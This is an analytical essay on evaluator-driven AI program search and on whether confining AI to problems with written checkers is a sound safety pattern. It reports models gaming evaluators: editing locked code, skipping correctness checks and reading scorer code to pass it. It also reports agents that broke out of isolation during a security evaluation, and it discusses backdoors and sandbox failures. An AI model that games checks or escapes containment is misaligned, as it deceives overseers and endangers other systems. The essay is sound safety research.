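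*Countdown-Code* (2026), which trained language models with reinforcement learning, found that cheating began around the time the true reward stopped rising or, for some models, fell. Cheating could have partly caused this, because a model that earns its reward by cheating gets less training in solving the problem. If a lack of honest progress also encourages cheating, the later part of a long search is the riskiest. On the programming-contest problems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the typical run found its best program about halfway through.

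### Do better proposers make matters worse?

The expected number of exploits in a search is p multiplied by N, where p is the probability that a sample exploits the evaluator and N is the number of samples. A stronger proposer can change both. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, so p could rise several hundredfold before a search produced more exploits than it did with FunSearch.

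In the circle-packing experiments in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, fewer samples did not mean fewer exploits. Vesper and OpenEvolve both used GPT-5.2-Codex with a budget of 40 million tokens. Without screening, Vesper's coding agents wrote 452 programs per run, against OpenEvolve's 1,510, and passed OpenEvolve's final score after only about 5 million tokens. With screening, Vesper flagged an average of 26 out of 338 programs as hacks.

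The model was probably not the only cause. OpenEvolve asks the model for one answer at a time, and its runs produced no impossible scores. Vesper's agents can read the evaluation code and run tests, which gives them more ways to find a flaw in the evaluator. However, the OpenEvolve runs had no screening, so less extreme exploits could have gone unnoticed.

Simple exploits don't need a strong model. In the cache study's longest run, the proposer was a fairly small open model with reasoning turned off, yet it edited locked code twice in 1,500 iterations. Deleting five characters could well have been a mistake. More elaborate exploits probably do need a strong model. Bäuerle and colleagues attribute the ingenuity of AlphaEvolve's hacks to the language model that writes the code, and random changes would hardly ever produce a new type of list with its own definition of length.

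Zhao and colleagues found the opposite trend. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test results, although even the strongest still had one. They treat any such gap as reward hacking, but a weak model may be unable to make the features work together. The smaller gaps are therefore better evidence of skill at writing software than of less inclination to cheat. Either way, a user who sees only the visible tests gets a program that passes them but doesn't work.

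More searching did not remove the gap, and in the worst runs it often grew. The gap was also larger for larger tasks. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking on coding problems, found that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate on ambiguous problems. All three commercial coding agents in the study hacked far more often on ambiguous problems.

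These results don't support the claim that more capable models generally cheat more. Training, access to the evaluator and the clarity of the task seem to matter too. But a capable model that does cheat can find exploits that a weaker one would miss, so an evaluator that worked with an earlier model needs to be tested again with a more capable one.

### Patching the same evaluator again and again

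Language models can also look for flaws in an evaluator before a search begins. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated this with three roles. A "hacker" tries to pass the evaluator without solving the task, a "fixer" patches each flaw the hacker finds, and a "solver" tests whether the patched evaluator still accepts legitimate solutions. The hacker and fixer used Gemini 3 Flash, and the researchers then attacked the patched evaluator with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

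On KernelBench, the success rate of known exploits fell from 62% to 0%. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, it fell only from 50% to 39%. The success rate of attacks without hints fell further there, from 39% to 17%. The KernelBench tasks share one evaluator, so a patch for one task can protect all of them, whereas Terminal Bench needs different checks for different tasks. The known Terminal Bench exploits also came from people, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that some require creative leaps that the agents miss.

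Letting the hacker read the evaluator's code helped. In one KernelBench task, hackers with access to the code twice used an exploit that hackers without access had not found in 49 attempts.

Patches can also be too strict. The final KernelBench evaluator at first rejected every honest solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro. To save computing, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single reference solution. It didn't load custom GPU code in the standard way, so it kept passing after a patch blocked that method. When they relaxed the patches, 98% of honest solutions passed and the known exploits still failed. But the same relaxation let 41% of the known exploits succeed against the fifth-round evaluator, so much of that evaluator's apparent security had come from rejecting everything. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%.

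An October 2026 follow-up by several of the same researchers adds isolation. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, moved each evaluator into a separate environment that receives only a list of output files, then repeated the patching. GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker OpenAI model, did the repairs on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. These are the results when Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 5 attempted the tasks:

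| Evaluator | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published exploits as hints | Attacks by agents that can read the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Isolated, repaired once | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| Isolated, repaired repeatedly | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Isolation stopped most published exploits but made almost no difference to an attacker that could read the evaluator's code. Even under isolation, such an attacker can find the weak checks and submit outputs that pass them. Repeated rounds of repair helped more than a single round, but across three attacking models, agents that could read the code still succeeded in 40% to 63% of attempts. This matters for any search where the proposer can see the evaluator's code.

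These attackers were told to cheat, so their success rates don't estimate p in an ordinary search, but an ordinary search makes far more attempts. Across three benchmarks, Opus 5 beat the original evaluators on 295 tasks. After the repairs, it failed all three attempts on 201 of those tasks. Even if each attack had a 20% chance of beating an evaluator, all three would fail about half the time.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found less sign that patching would end. The study used reinforcement learning to train a language model to score well under simulated regulations, such as rules on drug patents. Whenever the model found a loophole, the system added a written rule against it. In five simulations extended to 100 rounds, the best scores came early, but new loopholes kept accumulating, and later strategies often kept the old mechanism while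 sounding more compliant. Making the penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many known loopholes the model eventually found. Another language model simulated the consequences, so the study is evidence about rules written in ordinary language rather than evaluators written in code.

The patches in that study often targeted the wording of a strategy instead of what made it work. Evaluator code can have the same problem, but a repair can also remove a whole class of exploits:

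| Cause | Repair that only moves the failure | Repair that can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | Reject the exploit already seen | Test the condition itself, such as the number of tokens |
| Approximate test | Use a finer grid | Prove a bound that covers the gaps |
| Tampering | Ban a known trick | Isolate the evaluator and accept only plain data |
| Fitting the test instances | Add the instance that failed | Prove the general claim, or limit the claim to the tested workload |
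| Selection on noise | Replace the winner with the runner-up | Measure the winner once on fresh data |
| Wrong quantity | Add another term to the score | Decide again what to measure |

Each repair in the last column fixes only the failure it targets. A token count stops policies from keeping too many tokens, however long the search runs, as long as candidates cannot change the count or the limit, but it does not stop a policy from fitting the benchmark's questions. Choosing a better quantity to measure can take several rounds. After the 4×4 method was found, other researchers addressed its use of complex numbers, its number of additions and its accuracy one after another.

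Some task requirements leave no evidence that an evaluator can check. One Terminal Bench task asks an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. The evaluator runs in a container without access to the underlying storage, so it can confirm only that the file is gone, which would also be true after an ordinary deletion. Zhong and colleagues conclude that no patch to the evaluator can fix such a task, and that its designers would have to change the testing infrastructure.

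## Is restricting search to problems with a written evaluator a workable safety pattern?

When a task leaves no evidence that an evaluator can check, one option is to keep powerful search away from it. Several AI safety proposals point toward a general rule that would allow AI systems to exceed human ability only on problems where human-written code checks the output, and would have people use only output that passes. People would not have to understand or trust the system, because a wrong answer would fail the check.

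FunSearch's 512-vector cap set shows the appeal of restricting search to problems with a written evaluator, because anyone can check the set without trusting the model behind it. It is much less clear that the restriction works for scheduling functions, chip circuits or scientific software, or that developers would keep to it under commercial pressure.

### Services, oracles and guarantees

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that highly capable AI does not have to be a single agent pursuing its own goals. He proposed instead a large collection of *services*, each performing a bounded task. His example of a service that could be superhuman and still safe is language translation. Some services would develop other services, so AI could improve quickly without any one system improving itself.

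Part of his argument is that optimizing a system for a narrow task limits what else it can do, much as a race car makes a poor bus. If developers also optimize for using less computing power, the process tends to remove abilities that don't help with the task. For this to work, he says, the objective has to be limited in space, time and scope, and has to penalize resource use and side effects. His proposal also covers more than problems with written evaluators, since he holds that a system can focus strongly on a task that nobody has specified formally.

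Another proposal is the *oracle*, a system that only answers questions. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and others studied ways to confine one. An oracle's answers can still do harm if people act on them, so a stricter version returns only answers that a computer can verify, such as proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add proven facts to a library. It would learn from mathematics and computer science alone, so it would know little about the outside world. The program that checks its proofs could be a few hundred lines long, and people would not need to understand the agent or the proofs.

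Their larger proposal, guaranteed safe AI, extends checking from proofs to actions in the world. A *world model* describes mathematically what the system's outputs would cause. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the model, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. Checking a scheduling function this way requires a world model, but checking a cap set doesn't, because the property belongs to the vectors themselves. Google's data center simulator had a similar role, though Google used it to estimate efficiency, not to prove safety.

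*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, objects that this only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the world model matches the world. The speaker's example is a proposal to make DNA synthesis machines prove each sequence safe for humans, which would take biological knowledge that nobody has. The speaker also points out that neural networks with billions of parameters are far too large for verification tools. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve avoid that difficulty because their evaluators check the output, not the language model, but the objection about world models still applies whenever the output is more than a mathematical object.

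Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A model can also include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan provably safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, which is about 90% for ε = 0.001 and n = 100.

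A search makes this less reassuring. Suppose that one design in 1,000 looks good only because of an error in the model, and that such designs get the highest scores. A design picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being one of them, but the highest-scoring of 10,000 almost certainly is. The cache policy that seemed to beat Mockingjay in ChampSim was one such design.

### The argument in five premises

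The case for the pattern rests on these claims:

1. The evaluator captures what matters.
2. The proposer affects the world only through output that the evaluator has scored.
3. That output has no harmful property that the score ignores.
4. Enough valuable work fits this form.
5. Developers will keep to it.

A system restricted to problems with a written evaluator can still do harm if the evaluator is wrong, if the proposer can affect the world in some other way, or if the output hides a danger. The restriction might also be safe but make little difference if too little work can be done this way or developers abandon it.

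### Does the evaluator capture what matters?

In most of the cases so far, at least one version of the evaluator missed something its author cared about. Even a formal specification for quantum circuits had a loophole in how it counted gates. How much this matters depends on how people use the result. The reported harm in these cases was wasted work, a corrected announcement and some crashed servers, but the same kind of error would matter much more in a rule that set drug doses.

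The best response is a second check that plays no part in the search. Nagda and colleagues searched with a fast evolved evaluator and then confirmed the final gadgets by brute force. The search could not adapt to the brute-force check because it never received a score from that check. An exact check like this also stays reliable with repeated use, unlike held-out data.

But a second check helps only if it doesn't repeat the evaluator's mistake. In the cache study, the wider benchmark that followed the search didn't count tokens either, so the policies that kept everything did well on it too. A hack that scored slightly below perfect might have gone unnoticed.

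Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification should be possible to satisfy completely, so that there is no reward for going further. They also warn that a proxy for something like "harm" can track it well in normal use but stop doing so once a system optimizes for the proxy. AlphaEvolve's evaluators do reward going further, since a larger graph or a faster kernel always scores higher. The two ideas can work together if whoever writes the evaluator separates the safety conditions from the score. In Borg, for example, the evolved function rates machines but cannot add one to the list of those able to run a job.

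If breaking a separate condition would raise the score, selection still favors programs that break it without detection, so the check on the condition has to be exact. That is a smaller requirement than an evaluator that captures everything. For example, Google did not need a perfect measure of efficiency to be sure that Borg would never put a job on a machine without enough memory.

### Does the proposer act only through scored output?

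The evaluator usually has to run a candidate program to score it, so the code runs before it has been checked. A search with a million samples can execute hundreds of thousands of programs that nobody has read. Scoring is therefore a built-in exception to the rule that people use only what has been checked.

The usual safeguard is a *sandbox*, an environment where a program can run but cannot reach the network, other programs or files outside its own folder. A program that builds cap sets loses almost nothing in a strict sandbox, because it needs only a processor and some memory. Other problems require more access. A GPU kernel has to run on a real GPU to be timed realistically, and scientific software needs the dataset. Customers of Google's commercial AlphaEvolve run candidate programs on their own computers, so the strength of the sandbox depends on the customer.

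These systems have two boundaries to protect, one between the candidate and the evaluator and another between both of them and everything else. Nearly all the documented failures crossed the first. Sakana's kernels avoided the correctness check, and OpenEvolve's proposer changed code it was supposed to leave alone. Zeng and colleagues built isolated evaluators that protect this boundary, which makes scores more reliable but does not by itself protect a company's network.

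In the work of Kramár and colleagues, overlong prompts accidentally crashed the servers. This was the main effect beyond the evaluator. A sandbox that controls network access might not prevent such crashes, because the servers were part of the evaluation. Preventing them would require limits on the resources each candidate can use.

Output can also affect the world before anything has checked it, because users read the best programs, their comments and the summaries that a language model writes about them. A misleading comment could make a user more confident in a bad program. If the result is a mathematical object, such as a set of 512 vectors, a careful user can avoid this by keeping the object, which has no comments, and ignoring the program. But that user could miss something useful, since the researchers found the symmetry behind FunSearch's best admissible sets by reading the code.

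### What the score ignores

Even an exact evaluator can give different outputs the same score. A cap set is still a cap set after any reversible linear change of coordinates, with or without a shift. In eight dimensions there are about 2^113 such changes, so a proposer could return up to that many versions of the same set, all with a score of 512. The choice among them could carry at most about 113 bits, or 14 characters of text, which is harmless because nothing acts on it.

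A program leaves much more room for undetected flaws, because it does something when it runs. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of using a language model to translate software from one programming language to another. They ask for proof that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks specified classes of security flaw. A program with a flaw outside those classes would still pass.

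Neural networks are even harder to check. The same paper cites research showing that someone can plant a hidden behavior in a model, and that others cannot realistically detect it unless they know what triggers it. If an evolved program trains a network, testing the network on sample inputs therefore can't rule out a hidden behavior. In present systems, an accidental fault is more likely than a planted one, but it can be just as hard to detect. For example, the evaluator for AlphaEvolve's encryption code tested only the current settings, so it could not reveal errors that might occur with later settings.

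One response is to prefer short programs that people can read. The Borg function, for example, is too short to do much besides its intended job. But short programs can still be hard to understand. Herrmann and Pallez needed repeated experiments to understand a FunSearch packing rule only a few lines long. AlphaEvolve's programs can run to hundreds of lines.

Another is to turn learned behavior into code and prove the code correct. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by a supporter of this approach, describes an automated method that took a neural network trained to add numbers and converted the algorithm the network had learned into Python code. A proof in Dafny, a language for verified software, then showed that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. The speaker calls this a toy example. It is also a favorable one, because addition has an agreed definition,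 unlike most of what neural networks do.

Narrow deployment is a more general safeguard, because it limits the damage even when nobody has found the flaw. The evolved tile-size rule for Gemini's training can slow a matrix multiplication but cannot make its result wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues say that operators can approve a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. They also recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong and keeping a trustworthy backup ready. A scheduler could use its old scoring function as the backup.

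Advice is harder to contain because its effect depends on the person who receives it. Drexler argues that training an advisor on how well clients do after hearing its advice can favor advice that manipulates their decisions, while training it on how accurately it predicts the result of each option removes that incentive. He adds that competition may still favor systems with appealing messages, and no evaluator described so far could measure whether a message is manipulative.

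### How much valuable work fits?

AlphaEvolve's white paper covers more than 50 mathematical problems. Novikov and colleagues report that the system matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Those figures are impressive, but the team chose only problems that code can score, so they don't show how much work can be scored that way.

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, from code translation to a system that designs ways to stabilize the climate. Their household robot would have to tidy rooms without harming anyone, and their medical system would have to diagnose diseases precisely. Nobody has code that can check whether a robot or a diagnosis meets such a requirement. The paper ranks specifications from level 0, meaning no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in any situation. Most of the evaluators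 in the earlier cases would be around level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties.

It similarly ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 and considers levels 8 to 10 strong enough for a guarantee. The random inputs that tested AlphaEvolve's attention code would rank at about level 3, and the Lean proofs for quantum circuits at level 9. The pattern can therefore provide very different degrees of assurance, even when every problem has a written evaluator.

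Running a data center is too broad a job for a written evaluator, but the pattern can still apply to part of it. The paper's specification for this task includes business agreements, legal limits such as caps on computing power, and protection against intruders. AlphaEvolve worked on one formula within the job, and its evaluator measured only how well Borg used its machines. The rest of Google's software and staff dealt with everything else.

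Drexler expects narrow services to add up to general ability, which would let the pattern cover much more. Each service could have its own evaluator, but those evaluators would not test the combination, and Drexler expects unintended interactions between services to be routine. The coding agents that Zhao and colleagues tested had this problem on a small scale. Their features often passed separate tests but failed together.

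The range of checkable work is growing, mainly because language models are getting better at formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training one model to translate statements from papers into formal language and another to prove them, with both learning from the successes. A translation would count as correct if the prover succeeded and the formal statement was as useful for later results as the original. This filter is sensible but inexact, because a translation error that makes a statement easier to prove also makes it more likely to pass. Training would therefore favor such errors unless the usefulness test caught them.

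The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but doubts that it can replace general AI. Explicit code is unlikely to beat machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so some demand for unchecked systems will remain, along with their risks. Consistent with this, evaluator-driven search has done well on matrices, graphs and schedulers but has contributed much less where success depends on human judgment.

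The work this pattern covers tends to be less dangerous. Drexler considers expertise in theorem proving or engineering design safer than the flexible skills that systems need to act in the physical world or influence people. Requiring a written evaluator would exclude many of the riskiest activities, but also many useful ones.

### Will developers keep to it?

Drexler argues that companies have little practical reason to build self-modifying general agents, because services can deliver the same benefits with less risk. Evidence from program search suggests otherwise, at least for giving proposers more freedom. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Vesper's agents packed circles to a total radius of 2.63599 without screening, while OpenEvolve reached 2.54142 with the same model and number of tokens.

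Spending more did not bring OpenEvolve level with Vesper. With about $392 to spend on GPT-5.2, as much as Vesper's stronger runs cost, OpenEvolve generated 4,239 programs, and its best score was 2.502. Vesper reached 2.63586 for $42 with a cheap model. Its advantage could be smaller on problems other than circle packing, but a company that saw these results would have a strong reason to replace a model that only returns text with an agent that can use tools.

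The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that restricting AI to tools is unstable, because somebody can ask the tool which action to take next, carry out the answer automatically and repeat. The only difference between the tool and an agent is then "a trivial for-loop". An evaluator-driven system already has the loop. A retailer's search would only analyze data if it scored pricing rules on past sales, but it would act on the world if it scored them by trying each one on real customers, even though every candidate received a score.

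Developers can also depart from the rule gradually. Some mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues let a language model draft the evaluator and corrected it later, and Nagda and colleagues had AlphaEvolve evolve an evaluator. These may be reasonable choices, but they mean that people accepted the evaluator's code rather than wrote it. Google Cloud's four-step recipe has no separate review before deployment.

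One response is to write the restriction into law. *Provably Safe AI* proposes that general AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as the sale of drugs without such bounds is. Regulators would have to decide which bounds count, and most current systems could not supply any.

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that once good specifications and verification methods exist, each new system will take less work to check, so developers will have less reason to skip checking. Attempts to harden benchmarks give this mixed support, because one patch could protect many KernelBench tasks but not many Terminal Bench ones. The work should therefore shrink fastest in fields with many similar problems. Drexler himself is skeptical of strict confinement, and he titled one section "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed".

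### General models, faster training and harmful goals

Drexler argues that a system optimized for one task should lose the abilities it doesn't need, so a translation system would be unable to plan a route. AlphaTensor, which learned only about matrix multiplication, fits this description. AlphaEvolve instead uses general Gemini models as its proposers, and Novikov and colleagues report that it went beyond AlphaTensor's results. Training one broad model and using it for everything was evidently worthwhile.

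The restriction therefore limits what the model may do inside the loop, not what it is able to do. The prover that Dalrymple and colleagues describe would be safer in this respect, because it would lack the knowledge of people and institutions that a general model could misuse. With a general model, safety depends much more on the sandbox and on how little the model can do besides return text. The same model may also be available outside the loop, without an evaluator.

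Some outputs of the search also make general models faster to train. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The evaluator measured the kernel's speed, with no sign of error, but it could not measure whether faster training is desirable. Drexler argues that basic AI research needs little human supervision because its results don't affect the world directly. A kernel does no harm by itself, but it brings forward the next general model, which people will use for many things that no evaluator checks. The 1% effect is small, though, and the same loop has also improved classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

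Those classifiers had a defensive purpose, but the search loop doesn't require one. Anyone who can write a score for a harmful goal can search for programs that achieve it, and an accurate evaluator would make that search more effective. Drexler lists help for bad actors among the risks of AI services. The safety pattern protects users from the system but doesn't stop them from using it to harm others.

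A written evaluator gives reviewers something definite to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues see this as an advantage of formal specifications, since regulators and outsiders can read them and challenge their assumptions. But reviewers need access to the evaluator. With Google's commercial AlphaEvolve, the evaluator can stay on the customer's computers, so Google does not need to receive its code. Google could still look for warning signs in the problem descriptions and in the programs its models write.

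### From closed loops to agents

In a closed loop like FunSearch's, the proposer can only return text in response to a prompt, and it learns about the evaluator only from its prompts. Coding agents can do more. According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, a Vesper agent can work for up to an hour before it submits a program, and it decides which files to read, which tests to run and which code to change.

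The evaluator scores the submitted program but not the steps that led to it. If an agent runs 50 commands per program, a search with 452 programs, the number Vesper's stronger model wrote per run without screening, involves 22,600 actions that the evaluator never scores. Only the agent's permissions and the sandbox limit what those actions can do, so the proposer no longer affects the world only through scored output.

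The results can still be trustworthy. In Google's quantum-circuit study, a separate program checked that the agents had not altered the specification. This protects the theorem from tampering, but a verifier that runs at the end cannot restrict what the agents do while looking for a proof.

Communication between agents weakens another original safeguard. Drexler argues that collusion between AI services is easy to avoid, partly because a fixed function can't negotiate or adapt to another system's purpose. Agents that share a wiki or a database can do both. Sharing information helped the quantum teams, so developers who prevented it would lose some performance.

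The AI testing organization METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a July security evaluation seemed to do so mainly to understand the evaluation's scorer. That setting was very different from a closed loop, because the agents could take many steps, act on other computers and message one another, and the isolation meant to contain them failed.

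A model that only returns text can also produce programs that exploit the scorer, as the cache study showed. But it cannot investigate the scorer between answers, and it can reach other computers only if a candidate program does so when the evaluator runs it. That leaves a much narrower opening, and a sandbox without network access can close most of it. The incident is therefore weak evidence against closed loops and much stronger evidence against treating a set of tool-using agents as a closed loop.

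### Conditions under which the pattern holds

The pattern is workable for a limited class of problems, if developers meet several conditions at once. The evidence for them varies a good deal:

| Condition | Evidence for it | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| An exact check covers whatever leaves the loop, or a stricter second check does | Cap sets and Ramsey graphs that anyone can recheck; gadgets confirmed by brute force | Cache policies that kept every token also passed a wider test |
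| Candidates cannot reach the evaluator | On Terminal Bench, isolation cut the success of published exploits from 95.4% to 18.3% | Some of Sakana's kernels avoided the correctness check |
| Programs run in a sandbox cut off from other systems | Little direct evidence; it follows mostly from how sandboxes work | The July 2026 agents got past their isolation |
| The proposer returns only text or plain data | OpenEvolve's circle-packing runs produced no impossible scores | With the same model, Vesper's tool-using agents produced scores above 10 billion |
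| The result has a narrow role and a fallback | Borg's function ran across the fleet for more than a year and can only rate machines that are able to run a job | A packing rule evolved on one workload came last on all 12 datasets of a wider benchmark |
| People review the goal and the evaluator, and review them again after each run | Researchers and agents found and closed loopholes in the quantum specifications | A cache policy's false gain in ChampSim came from an operation the simulator did not support |

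Several of these comparisons are loose. Vesper and OpenEvolve differ in other ways besides how much freedom they give the proposer, and the packing rule was never in production, so its poor results did no harm. All the evidence on Borg comes from Google.

The sandbox has the weakest support, and it becomes more important as proposers gain tools. Researchers could test it the way Zhong and colleagues tested evaluators, by asking capable agents to defeat it and fixing the flaws they find. The test needs a second barrier that the agents are not trying to defeat, because the July evaluation showed that a hacking exercise can spread beyond its intended targets.
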